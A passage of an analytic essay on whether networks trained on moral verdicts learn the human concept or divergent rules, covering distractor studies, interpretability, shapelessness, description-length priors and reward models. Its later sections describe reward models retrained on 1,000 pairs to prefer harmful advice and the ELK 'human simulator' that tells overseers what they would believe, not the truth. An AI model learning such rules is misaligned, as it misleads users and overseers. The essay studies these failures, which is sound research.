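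Fraser and colleagues also give an example of how little a correct answer can reveal. Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would agree with that ranking. So would someone who thinks both acts are wrong because they break a rule against killing. The two disagree about whether running over one person to save four is permissible, and the ranking does not show which view Delphi's judgements fit.

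The questionnaires have a similar limit. A network that had learned wrong* could agree, as people do, that causing suffering is wrong and that fairness matters, because these general statements aren't about the kinds of act it judges differently from us.

### Irrelevant stories and language models

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested general language models on moral questions with added material that should not change the answer. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures as "moral distractors", with ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant in each set. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which could excuse a person from ordinary duties.

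In the first task, the model reads a story, and then a scenario that begins with "Later", and chooses between two actions. Some scenarios are dilemmas, but 687 of them have a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver instead of ignoring him. Where one action follows a moral rule and the other breaks it, the researchers calculated

probability of moral action = p(follows) / [p(follows) + p(breaks)].

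For example, if the model gives 60 per cent to the answer that follows the rule and 20 per cent to the other, the result is 75 per cent. They averaged over both orders of the options, so a preference for whichever answer comes first would not affect the result.

In the other two tasks, the model judges someone else. One uses 500 short questions from Delphi's training collection, and the other uses 250 posts from a Reddit forum that was also a source for ETHICS. The table shows the largest effects of unpleasant stories.

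| Task and measure | Model | Compared with no story | Compared with a neutral story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear choices: probability of moral action | Llama-3.2-3B | down by over 30% | down by over 10% at most, in any model |
| Short questions: probability of "It's wrong" | Qwen3-4B | up by over 20% | up by over 15% |
| Reddit posts: probability that everyone is at fault | Gemma-3-4B | up by 7.1% | up by 4.5% |

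The first figure is striking but needs careful interpretation. It comes from one small model, and all the stories, including the pleasant ones, made that model less likely to choose the moral action. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from putting any story before the question, which looks more like general fragility than a response to unpleasant content. The effect of unpleasantness itself, measured by comparison with neutral stories, is much smaller.

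The effect is still too regular to be noise, since across the models, unpleasant stories produced the lowest rates of moral action and generally made verdicts on other people harsher. GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI and the only one of the four that isn't small, was much steadier. Its verdicts on other people did not change significantly in either task, but unpleasant stories did make it significantly less likely to choose the moral action in the clear cases. Shaw and colleagues also tested two models with pictures, which had much weaker effects than stories. The largest average shift was under 2 per cent.

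Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and for two of them it made the effect larger. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

### Have the models copied a human weakness?

Shaw and colleagues took the idea from experiments on people. In a 1997 study, shoppers were more helpful near pleasant smells such as cinnamon rolls. In a 1975 study, people were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Other experiments linked disgusting smells to disapproval of gay marriage. The language models shifted in the same direction, so they may have learned from human writing that people in unpleasant circumstances behave worse and judge more harshly.

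The comparison is loose, however, because Shaw and colleagues did not give their stories and scenarios to human participants, so their data don't show how much people's answers would shift. The older experiments measured other things, such as whether passers-by helped a stranger, and critics have questioned their validity. The results therefore support a resemblance in the direction of the effect but not in its size.

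Qwen3-4B's written reasoning suggests how the copying might work. After a story about an untidy roommate, the model wrote that the experience might have put the user "in a bad mood", and discussed what such a person would be likely to do. Even an accurate prediction of how an irritable person would act can be bad moral advice.

A shortcut based on tone could produce the same shifts, because an unpleasant story makes the tone more unpleasant. Researchers could test this with stories in which the unpleasant event happens to a stranger in another town. The tone would be the same, but the person who chooses would have no reason to be in a bad mood. If the shifts remained, tone would be the better explanation.

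### Features that followed the word "morally"

Researchers also look inside models for the parts that produce their moral verdicts. They often give a model prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and look for parts whose activity affects whether the model continues with "justified" or "wrong". Liga and colleagues noticed that a part found this way could be responding to the moral content, to someone's conduct being up for judgement, or just to the word "morally".

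To tell these apart, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, and five people checked them. In 80 of the final pairs, one version is morally better, such as comforting a crying child instead of mocking one. In 107, the difference concerns prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The other 40 don't concern anyone's conduct, such as a good and a bad harvest. They gave the models each phrase both with and without "morally" at the end.

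Part of the study examines features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity at some layer as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. Each pattern is a feature. Liga and colleagues had 14 such sets, from seven of their 14 models. In each set, they located features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, then swapped the last words of the prompts. The table shows the average activity of 91 of these features in one small model.

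| Prompt | Last word | Average activity |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | morally | 0.150 |
| Moral | typically | 0.007 |
| Neutral | as originally written | 0.001 |
| Neutral | morally | 0.096 |

The features mostly responded to the word "morally". On the new pairs, in all 14 sets, their activity for phrases like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" was between 70 and 99 per cent of their activity for moral phrases. They were nearly inactive when "morally" was absent.

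The models still preferred the better version of a pair when "morally" was absent, so their verdicts did not depend on the word. The search for features, however, relied on a shortcut, because every moral prompt in it ended in "morally" and the neutral prompts did not. The sets of features also captured very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, which makes them a poor guide to the verdicts. Smaller groups of features, chosen to separate moral phrases from other judgements of conduct, did respond mainly to moral content in 11 of the 14 sets.

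Experiments on attention heads give better evidence about the verdicts themselves. For each pair, Liga and colleagues ran the model on the worse version but copied in one head's output from the better version, and measured how far the answer moved. They calculated what share of the total effect came from the ten heads that an earlier search had identified as moral. With "morally" in the prompt, this share was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without that word, the ratio was 0.90. Disabling the ten heads shrank the gap between acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent in a typical model, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

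So these models seem to judge a theft with much the same machinery as a rude remark. Without the cue word, the heads again had the same share for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. This might help to explain why a story about a foul smell can affect a moral verdict, since the same heads may respond to both. Nobody has tested that link, and shared machinery doesn't have to cause confusion. The models could still tell the kinds of judgement apart. When the prompt asked which standard a phrase fell under, they agreed with the human checkers 81 to 92 per cent of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or exchanging the internal direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent, and weakened other verdicts less or not at all.

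### Has anyone tested for an exception like wrong*?

None of these studies tests for a systematic exception of that kind. Both ETHICS tests and Delphi's unseen examples come from the same collections as their respective training examples. The irrelevant stories come closest, because they add a condition to a familiar case. But they shift the judgement gradually, depending on how pleasant the story is, whereas a gruesome rule would reverse it outright.

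A direct test would be easiest with a network that researchers train on moral labels themselves, because they know exactly which cases it has seen. They could remove every example in which someone makes a promise by video call, train several networks on the rest, and compare the networks' verdicts on pairs of broken promises that differ only in how the person made the promise. If the networks had only become less certain about video calls, their mistakes would go in both directions and vary with the random seed. If they had learned an exception, they would reverse their verdicts in the same way in case after case.

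It is much harder to find a condition that was absent from a general language model's training. The training text includes fiction and philosophy about technologies that don't exist, and may already include a story about selling copied memories along with a moral judgement of it.

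## Is the human moral concept simple for a network?

A preference for simple functions helps a network learn the human rule only if that rule is simple. The lengths given so far, such as 100 bits for the human rule and 110 for wrong*, are hypothetical. Nobody has measured the real lengths, and for an untrained network they depend on its design and how its inputs are encoded. Some philosophers have also argued that the human rule may be impossible to state briefly, or at all, without moral words.

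### Cases with nothing else in common

John McDowell suggested in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) that wrong acts might share nothing that we can state in non-moral terms, an idea Simon Blackburn called shapelessness. Most moral philosophers accept that moral facts supervene on other facts, meaning that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Someone who knew every non-moral fact about every act could then, in principle, match each complete description with the right verdict. But if wrong acts are shapeless, nobody could learn to extend these matches to new acts by studying non-moral descriptions alone.

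Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes two examples that philosophers have used to support the thesis that moral concepts are shapeless. Margaret Little observes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not. Simon Kirchin describes a young child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing may be kinder after all if someone has just hurt her feelings. Each new fact can change the verdict, and the list of relevant facts has no obvious end.

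Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, considers an outsider who tries to predict how a community uses an evaluative concept without engaging with its evaluations. If the concept had a non-evaluative shape, the outsider could learn to apply it correctly, and Roberts finds this implausible. A network trained from scratch on verdicts is in much the same position as this outsider. (Our earlier examples were generous to the network, because they gave it an input for harm. McDowell's followers could object that deciding what counts as harm is already part of making a moral judgement.)

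The shapelessness thesis is that no non-evaluative pattern exists, even in principle. Väyrynen stresses that the thesis doesn't follow from the pattern being too complex for anyone to express. But the distinction hardly matters for a network, because a pattern that takes a trillion bits to state is no more useful to a learner with 100,000 verdicts than no pattern.

The evidence for the thesis is fairly weak. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature, and McDowell claimed only that supervenience doesn't rule it out. Väyrynen also argues that the phenomenon behind the examples isn't limited to evaluative words. "Horse" and "red" are notoriously difficult to define without using the word itself or a close equivalent, and "painful" may be too. Yet image networks learn to recognise horses, so the fact that we can't define "cruel" in other words is poor evidence that a network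 can't learn it.

### What learning from finite examples requires

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the shapelessness thesis in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how facts ordinarily guide our verdicts. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we change our minds. If we later learn that many more people died as a result, we return to the first verdict.

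Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out and criticises an argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith. People meet only finitely many examples of a concept, but they can apply it to new cases. The three philosophers think the best explanation is that the cases share a feature that people pick up on. This feature may be enormously complex, or it may be a disjunction, such as "has F1 or F2 or F3". If the cases had nothing in common, they argue, we would be responding to a mess, and it would be incredible that we apply the same word to it so consistently.

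Each yes-or-no verdict gives a learner at most one bit of information, so 500 verdicts, for example, can distinguish at most 2^500 rules. If children reliably learn to apply "cruel" after 500 verdicts, and learn nothing about cruelty in other ways, they must start with a way of encoding rules that describes the right one in roughly 500 bits or fewer.

But this only shows that the rule is short in the child's code. McDowell can accept that, because he thinks people learn such concepts by sharing a "form of life", which includes their interests, feelings and sense of what is outrageous. Tsu's example is a grown man who dances in colourful costume in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer may recognise this as filial piety, while a foreigner could watch several such performances, see exactly what they have in common, and still not understand why the concept applies. The right rule is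 much shorter in the Chinese observer's code, even if both have seen the same examples.

Human reactions are natural events, so we might be able to state the pattern without moral words, as "what people with such brains and upbringings would condemn". Väyrynen makes the related point that tying moral concepts to human responses yields shapelessness only if we can't describe those responses in purely non-evaluative terms. Such a description would give the human rule a finite length, at least if the rule coincides with what people would condemn. But a learner that doesn't share our reactions would have to work out how they arise, and the description might have to include a good part of a human mind.

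The kind of disjunction Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow may also be of little use in new cases. Tsu's example is jade, a word that covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who has learned "jadeite or nephrite" can classify every known piece but has no basis for deciding whether to call a third, newly discovered mineral jade. Similarly, a rule that lists theft, assault, fraud and so on fits the familiar verdicts but gives no basis for deciding whether selling a copy of someone's memories is wrong. To judge that case, a learner needs to know what the items on the list have in common.

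Tsu also cites theories on which people don't learn a common feature. Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which suggests that they learn the properties of typical members. John Horty's work on default reasoning describes people as learning rules such as "birds fly", along with when those rules don't apply. If moral concepts work like this, a rough version that handles typical cases may be short even though the full concept is long. "Breaking a promise is wrong" takes very few bits, and most of the full concept's length comes from the circumstances that change the verdict.

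Tsu also reports Jay Garfield's objection that creatures like us can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear, but nobody has managed to state such a pattern even for "game". This objection is less convincing than it was in 2000, because neural networks trained on examples regularly learn patterns that neither they nor their designers can put into words. However, their success doesn't show whether they learned the same pattern people use.

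### A short word for a long concept

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, raised a similar worry about machines in his 2008 essay "Magical Categories". He was criticising a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then to reward more powerful machines for producing it. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, because these could count as smiles under the rule it had learned.

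He supports this by counting the possible concepts. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such pictures. A yes-or-no concept labels each picture one way or the other, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. To learn one of these concepts, a learner with no bias would need a label for every possible picture.

The count shows that a learner needs some bias, but it doesn't show that the human moral concept is especially hard to learn, because the same numbers apply to the concept "horse".

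Yudkowsky argues that we don't count a molecular smiley face as the kind of smile we wanted because we know what we wanted smiles for. He calls this kind of smile an unnatural category, since its boundary depends on many of our values, and we may have to work out our view of a strange case when we first meet it. We do this without noticing, so the answer seems obvious, and we underestimate how much a learner would need to know to reach it.

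The word "smile" is a short description only for a reader who already has human values. For a machine, the translation program whose length is the constant in the invariance theorem might have to contain most of what a human reader uses to understand the word.

Yudkowsky's best example involves information missing from the data. Suppose we train a machine on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece and then ask whether it would be murder to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose case divided the public. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case had no effect on the labels. A learner can't recover them from those labels, however good its bias, unless they follow from something that did affect the labels.

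Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligent machine could also build one that recognises human expressions better than people do, and that it would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a human one. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one kind of network. Hibbard's claim about recognition looks more plausible today than it did in 2008. A current language model, asked whether it would be good to fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, answers that it would not. It had already learned a great deal from text about what people want, so nobody had to label any smiley faces to teach it this.

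### Description length given a pretrained model

When engineers build a moral classifier or a reward model from a pretrained language model M, the relevant length is K(f | M), the length of the shortest program that computes the rule f when the program may consult M at no cost. It is related to the ordinary length by

K(f) ≤ K(M) + K(f | M) + c,

because a program can first build M and then use it to compute f. The constant c covers the instructions for joining the two parts. A rule can therefore be extremely long by itself and still be short given M. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits before any compression, which leaves a lot of room for knowledge about people.

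If M already computes the human rule internally, the remaining program only has to specify where. Suppose M has about a million internal features, and one of them is active when an act is wrong. Picking out one feature in a million takes about 20 bits, and specifying how to turn its activity into a verdict takes a few more.

This would greatly affect how soon a learner adopts the human rule instead of a shortcut. In the earlier example, the rule about harm and consent was 3,000 bits longer than the rule about violent words, and the learner switched to it after 20,000 cases. If pretraining cuts the difference to 150 bits, the learner switches after 1,000 cases. If pretraining makes the human rule shorter than the shortcut, the learner adopts it from the beginning, even when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut.

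But pretraining also makes shortcuts simpler to specify. Hostile wording, writing style and topic may each take about 20 bits too, so the human concept has to be about as easy to pick out as these shortcuts.

Language models do well on the ETHICS scenarios without training on the labels, which suggests that they acquire much of the concept from text. Liga and colleagues also report that their models often gave more weight to a harm to others than to the same harm to oneself, which is a recognisably moral distinction. But they found one direction in each model's internal activity that, when they added it, shifted every kind of judgement alike, including verdicts about theft, manners and even good and bad harvests. The simplest distinction for a network to pick out may therefore be a general one between good and bad, with the specifically moral distinctions being more complex.

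This success doesn't refute McDowell, because a language model is not an outsider in Roberts's sense. It was trained on what insiders wrote to each other in their own evaluative vocabulary, including their arguments, excuses and apologies, and not just on non-moral descriptions of acts. If learning a moral concept requires immersion in a form of life, training on this text may be a second-hand version of that immersion.

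### Morality or talk about morality

The obvious objection is that pretraining teaches a model how people talk about morality, which may differ from what is right or wrong. The model learns to predict the next word. Writers sometimes call things wrong because they believe they are, but they may also be quoting someone, trying to please their readers or writing a villain's dialogue. The rule that best predicts the word "wrong" is therefore something like "what this writer would call wrong here".

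Väyrynen similarly distinguishes the correct extension of a term from the set of things that competent speakers believe it applies to. A language model trained only on texts written before 1750 could learn that many writers of the time treated slavery as acceptable, and it could predict their verdicts on new cases very accurately. But someone of that time who called slavery wrong would not have been misusing the word "wrong". A classifier that predicted those writers' verdicts would disagree with her, and testing it on more texts from the period would not reveal a mistake.

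The rule "what such writers would say" is competitive with the human rule in description length, because pretraining directly trains a model to compute it. It might even be shorter.

However, talk about morality is not independent of the reasons behind it. Writers usually condemn a theft because of what it does to the victim. A model that represents harm and consent can predict millions of separate remarks with the same few concepts, which takes fewer bits than learning each writer's habits from scratch. The cheapest way to predict moral talk may therefore be to represent many of the considerations that people respond to, together with a description of how each kind of writer departs from them. (The features that merely followed the word "morally" show that a model can contain both kinds of item, and that a researcher can easily pick out the wrong one.)

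How serious the objection is also depends on what the engineers want. A good theory of what people say is mostly enough if they want a model to judge new cases as most present-day readers would. But the difference between what people say is wrong and what is wrong matters a great deal if they want the model to notice a wrong that hardly anyone writes about, perhaps because the victims can't write. Both rules give the same answers on the cases people usually test.

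### Reward models that learned to prefer harmful advice

No one has directly measured K(f | M) for a moral concept. A recent preprint, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026), offers some indirect evidence from attempts to reverse a model's preferences in one small area. Puri and Prakash used two openly available reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen, both already trained on 26 million comparisons. They retrained some copies of each on 1,000 pairs of responses to requests for medical advice, with the harmful response labelled as the better one, and other copies on 1,000 pairs of financial advice.

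One of the medical questions came from the parent of a two-year-old who had just had a first seizure during a fever. Both responses identified the likely cause. The sound one said a medical professional should see the child that day, while the harmful one said there was usually no need to rush to the emergency department. The two responses to a financial question differed on whether to give up an employer's pension contribution to pay off a credit card sooner.

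Puri and Prakash tried to keep the reward models from learning something more superficial than harm. They had a language model write the two responses to each question separately, and kept length and hedging similar. In half the cases the harmful advice was to do something dangerous, and in the other half it was to skip something necessary, so a general preference for action or caution would not work. The people asking stated no opinion that a response could flatter. A different language model wrote the 799 test pairs, which covered eight areas of advice.

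They also trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The table shows how often the Llama reward models preferred the harmful response.

| Test pairs | Before retraining | Politeness control | Trained on harmful medical advice | Trained on harmful financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven other areas of advice, average | 0% | 7.7% | 86.0% | 97.3% |
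| Relationships, the lowest of the seven for both harmful sets | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |

The Qwen models gave similar results. Across the seven other areas, they preferred the harmful response about 90 per cent of the time after medical training and 95 per cent after financial training. On open-ended questions, the figures were 23.7 and 51.0 per cent.

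### Why a broad reversal may be the cheaper one

At least two rules fit the 1,000 medical pairs without error. One is to prefer harmful advice on any subject, and the other is to prefer harmful advice about medicine and sound advice about everything else. A learner that minimises description length would pick whichever rule is shorter to describe given the pretrained model. The retrained models mostly followed the broader rule.

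Before retraining, the models preferred sound advice in all eight areas. The medical rule would have changed that preference in only one of them, so it is surprising that the broad rule, which changes far more behaviour, was apparently easier to learn. A natural explanation is that the reward model uses much the same internal distinction between harmful and sound advice in every area, and that training reversed this distinction. To confine the change to medicine, the model would also have had to detect the subject and make its preference depend on it.

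The areas have little in common on the surface. Dismissing a child's seizure doesn't look much like giving up a pension contribution. But a change in one area carried over to the other, which suggests that the models group them together in some way, even if no simple description without evaluative terms would.

Puri and Prakash cite related work on language models that supports this explanation. Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that a model can learn to be harmful in only one area if training penalises it for changing its behaviour elsewhere. But for parameter changes of the same size, the general solution fits the training data better, and it also survives random disturbances better. Both findings have an interpretation in bits. If we assume a bell-curve prior of width σ over changes to the parameters, a change Δ costs

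‖Δ‖² / (2σ² ln 2)

bits plus a constant, so a change twice as large costs four times as much. A solution that survives disturbance also needs fewer decimal places to write down. By this measure, the general solution is the cheaper one.

The drop on open-ended questions limits how broad this shared distinction can be. The questions included what to do about an unwanted husband, how to make money quickly, and which historical figures to invite to dinner. The medically trained Llama model preferred the harmful response 69 per cent of the time on the question about the husband, which is close to a request for advice, and never on the one about historical figures. The retrained Llama reward models still picked the best of four responses on 85 to 90 per cent of a standard benchmark's safety questions, down from 96 per cent before retraining. Puri and Prakash conclude that the models learned something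 narrower than harmfulness in general, which may be closer to "plausible but bad advice".

A general effect of narrow retraining may also explain part of the reversal. Narrow retraining of any kind seems to shrink the gap between the scores for sound and harmful responses, after which a small further shift is enough to reverse the preference. Before retraining, the Llama model scored sound responses about 37 points above harmful ones. Training on politeness cut this lead to 3 points, although it had nothing to do with harm. Training on harmful medical advice ended with the harmful responses 2.6 points ahead. After 10 of the 63 training steps, sound responses still led, but only by about 8 points. The shift still has to go in the same direction in all eight areas, but the smaller gap may make the reversal look easier than it otherwise would.

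The control is imperfect. Its politer responses were 29 per cent longer than the others and often contained exclamation marks. The control also preferred the harmful response in 9.5 per cent of all test pairs, which rose to 19.4 per cent when the researchers retrained every parameter of the model instead of a small added set. The harmful responses were also more reassuring, so a model might have learned to favour reassuring responses.

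Almost every result comes from a single training run, and both reward models come from the same laboratory. Language models wrote all the pairs, using the same method for the training and test questions. The reversal was also much weaker when the researchers trained ordinary language models on the same comparisons. The Llama language model preferred the harmful response in about 25 per cent of pairs before training and in 67 to 71 per cent afterwards, while the Qwen one rose only from about 23 per cent to between 30 and 31 per cent. How easily training produces a broad change therefore seems to depend on the model and on how its preferences are measured.

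Even a perfect replication would not settle whether the models' distinction covers the same cases as ours. A reward model that had learned "advice a cautious professional would criticise" would probably give the same results. Its judgements would also match ours about seizures and pensions, but might differ where professional caution is itself the mistake.

A more direct experiment would measure how much longer the medical rule is than the broad one. Researchers could mix the harmful medical pairs with correctly labelled pairs from other areas and count how many correct pairs it takes to keep the reversal within medicine. If a handful is enough, the medical rule is only slightly longer, and the models' preference for the broad rule is weak. If it takes thousands, the harm distinction is shared across subjects, and limiting it to one subject makes the rule much longer. Researchers could use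 the same method to test other conditions, including ones that no human moral rule contains.

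## Does simplicity bias make gruesome moral rules likely?

None of the studies described so far looked for a gruesome exception in a network trained on moral verdicts, so the case for expecting one rests on an argument:

1. Any finite set of verdicts fits many rules that disagree about new cases.
2. Apart from chance, the network's bias, its input code and its earlier training determine which of these rules it learns.
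3. None of these refers to the human concept as such.
4. So the learned rule may depart from human usage off-distribution, on cases from a different population than the training data.

The claim that nothing in the learner refers to the human concept is the easiest to dispute, because language models learn from a vast amount of text in which people use that concept. But the models are trained to predict the next word, so the concept shapes them only as far as it helps with prediction.

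Even if we grant all the premises, they show only that a network's moral concepts may diverge from ours. A process can arrive at a concept without referring to it. Nothing in a child's brain defines "wrong" either, so if the argument showed that divergence was probable, it would show the same for children. Yet most children come to apply the word roughly as the adults around them do.

To get from "may" to "probably will", we have to compare probabilities. Suppose for now that there is a single human rule h, and let D be the set of divergent rules that fit all the training verdicts. If training draws roughly from the prior, as it seems to in small networks, the probability of ending with a member of D instead of h is

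P(D) / (P(h) + P(D)),

where P(D) is the sum of the priors of all the rules in D. We can't count every rule equally, because trained networks do much better on held-out cases than a learner with no preference among rules would. The calculation has to use the bias they actually have.

### The price of an exception

The obvious objection is that simplicity bias makes rules with exceptions less likely. Under a description-length prior, adding an exception that takes k bits to state multiplies a rule's probability by 2^(-k). A 30-bit exception makes the rule about a billion times less probable than the human one.

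The reply is that there are a great many exceptions. A string of k bits can take 2^k forms, so there may be up to 2^k different exceptions of that length. Stating any exception also takes some bits for the equivalent of "except when", before the condition itself. If this costs c bits, the combined weight of all the k-bit exceptions, relative to the human rule, is at most

2^k × 2^(-(k + c)) = 2^(-c).

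The length k cancels out, so long exceptions as a group can be just as probable as short ones, even though each long exception is far less probable than a short one. The same cancellation makes P(K) nearly flat when researchers draw a network's parameters at random.

The total depends on details of the prior. Many codes include the length of each condition, so that a reader knows where the condition ends. One standard method adds about 2 log2(k) bits, and the combined weight of the k-bit exceptions then falls roughly as 1/k², which is still far slower than 2^(-k). The table compares three priors, with c = 10, a single exception of up to 100 bits, and a weight of 1 for the human rule.

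| Prior | Combined weight of rules with an exception |
|---|---|
| 2^(-K), and each exception must state its own length | about 0.001 |
| 2^(-K), with no such requirement | about 0.1 |
| 2^(-0.8K) | about 32,000 |

These figures are upper limits, because many descriptions pick out the same acts or no acts at all. The human rule is nearly certain to win under the first prior and nearly certain to lose under the last, so we can conclude little without measurements. No one has measured c, or the rate at which the prior falls, for moral rules in a language model. Small networks with the usual bias are closest to the middle row.

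Training data rule out some of these exceptions. An exception that affects 1 in 1,000 familiar accounts has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of fitting 10,000 of them. But an exception for promises made through a medium that nobody has used yet fits any number of familiar accounts. As the number of accounts grows, the combined weight of the exceptions therefore falls towards the weight of those that lie wholly off-distribution, and more accounts from the same sources won't reduce it below that.

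A network may also acquire an exception to a moral rule more easily than the exception's wording suggests. If an input never varied in training, the starting weights left on it can make the network treat later acts differently when that input changes.

### Would scattered exceptions matter?

Under the counting reply, a learned rule is more likely to have some exception, but that probability is spread over an enormous number of possible exceptions. Suppose an exception of k bits applies only when k independent yes/no conditions hold, so that it covers about one in 2^k new cases. With the prior in the middle row, the learned rule has about a 9 per cent chance of containing an exception but only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of misjudging a randomly chosen new case. Nearly all of that smaller chance comes from exceptions a few bits long.

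Scattered errors are also easy to correct by majority vote. If five networks each misjudge 1 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in about one case in 100,000.

This assumes that long exceptions are narrow, which isn't always true. The version of wrong* with an exact cut-off month takes 20 bits to specify but covers every later kind of act. A learner with a much weaker bias would also probably learn more than one exception.

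Rare errors matter more when something searches for them. Buckner describes a network that classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence after researchers altered the image in a way people can't see. In another experiment, face-recognition software identified a man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 per cent of the time when he wore glasses with a specially designed pattern. The designers used the network's parameters to find this pattern, which nobody would come across by accident. Training a policy against a reward model is a similar search, and it can find rare mistakes that a random sample of responses would miss.

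According to Buckner, many adversarial examples that fool one network also fool others, which often give the same wrong label. Researchers did not expect this at first. So image networks share some of the errors that a search finds, and voting among networks would not remove those. We should expect shared errors from features that many networks encode easily, so these errors look more like shortcuts than like Goodman's exceptions.

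The counting reply therefore refutes the claim that gruesome rules are negligible because each one is improbable. It doesn't show that networks probably learn one, or give a reason to expect any particular exception, such as wrong*. A divergence is easier to predict when a single rival rule is short or when the data favour it.

### A rule that predicts the raters

When people label the training data, one such rival is the rule that predicts their labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. The engineers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter only on scenes simple enough for people to label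 with confidence.

At least two reporters could fit those labels. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal information about the room into an answer. For example, if the predictor records what is at every position in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers on every simple scene. But if a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the translator will answer that the diamond is gone, while the simulator will answer that the diamond is still there.

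Christiano and colleagues point out that if the labels contain even one mistake, the human simulator fits them better, because it copies the mistake. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same training error, and it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find.

In a moral example, raters hurry through long accounts of medical treatment and overlook the last line, which shows that the patient refused in some accounts and had agreed after all in others. A rule about harm and consent judges these accounts correctly, but its judgments conflict with the recorded verdicts. A rule that ignores the last line of a long account predicts the verdicts better. If the raters' mistakes were random, neither rule could predict them, so neither would gain an advantage.

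We can use the crossover formula for description lengths to estimate when the rater rule gives the shorter total description. Suppose 2 per cent of the verdicts are predictable mistakes, equally often in each direction. The rule about harm and consent then needs about 0.14 extra bits per verdict. If the rater rule takes 10,000 more bits to state, it becomes the shorter description after about 71,000 verdicts. As with networks that learn to recognise where their data came from, collecting more of the same data makes the problem worse. Hiring raters who are more careful helps. If they made only 1 predictable mistake in 1,000, the crossover would be at about 880,000 verdicts.

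It is uncertain whether the rater rule is really longer. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a group of proposals based on the idea that a human simulator must contain a description of how people reason, so engineers might recognise it by its similarity to another model that predicts people's behaviour. But it also acknowledges that the simulator can be much simpler and faster than the translator in some cases. The post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* raises the same worry even for a system that has no other use for a model of people, although its author doesn't believe that human thinking works as the example assumes. A pretrained language model has many other uses for a model of people, so the rater rule may be only slightly longer, or even shorter.

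The diamond example is a worst-case exercise. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible way for it to fail, so their examples are meant to show that a method may fail, not that it probably will. For moral labels, though, we know that raters make systematic mistakes, so the formula gives a specific reason to expect the network to learn the rater rule once there is plenty of data.

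### Separating values from mistakes

To remedy this by working out which verdicts were mistakes and correcting them, a learner needs more than a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They represent a person's values by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and the person's way of choosing by a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and lapses. If π is the behaviour, meaning what the person does in every situation, then a pair (p, R) fits whenever

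p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely. Even so, every reward function fits the behaviour, because each can be paired with a planner that produces π. Unlike with wrong*, the difficulty is therefore not a shortage of data.

If a woman means to visit her father in hospital but keeps forgetting, most of us would say that she wants to visit him and has a poor memory. The table shows three degenerate pairs that fit her behaviour equally well.

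| What she values | How she chooses | Why she missed the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She would act this way whatever she valued | No reason |
| Doing exactly what she does | She always picks what she values most | She wanted to miss it |
| Doing anything except what she does | She always picks what she values least | She wanted to go, and always defeats herself |

All three pairs in the table have short descriptions, given her behaviour. Applying p to R generates π for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Each of the three can be described using only π and a few more instructions, so it is within a small constant of the shortest pair that fits.

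Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing the values hardly changes the length. Define the planner −p so that it does with any reward function what p does with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

So if "she loves her father and is forgetful" fits her behaviour, so does a description of about the same length in which her values are the exact opposite and her planner reverses them. An assistant that acted on the opposite values would do as much harm as it could. More generally, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour is at least half the worst possible regret.

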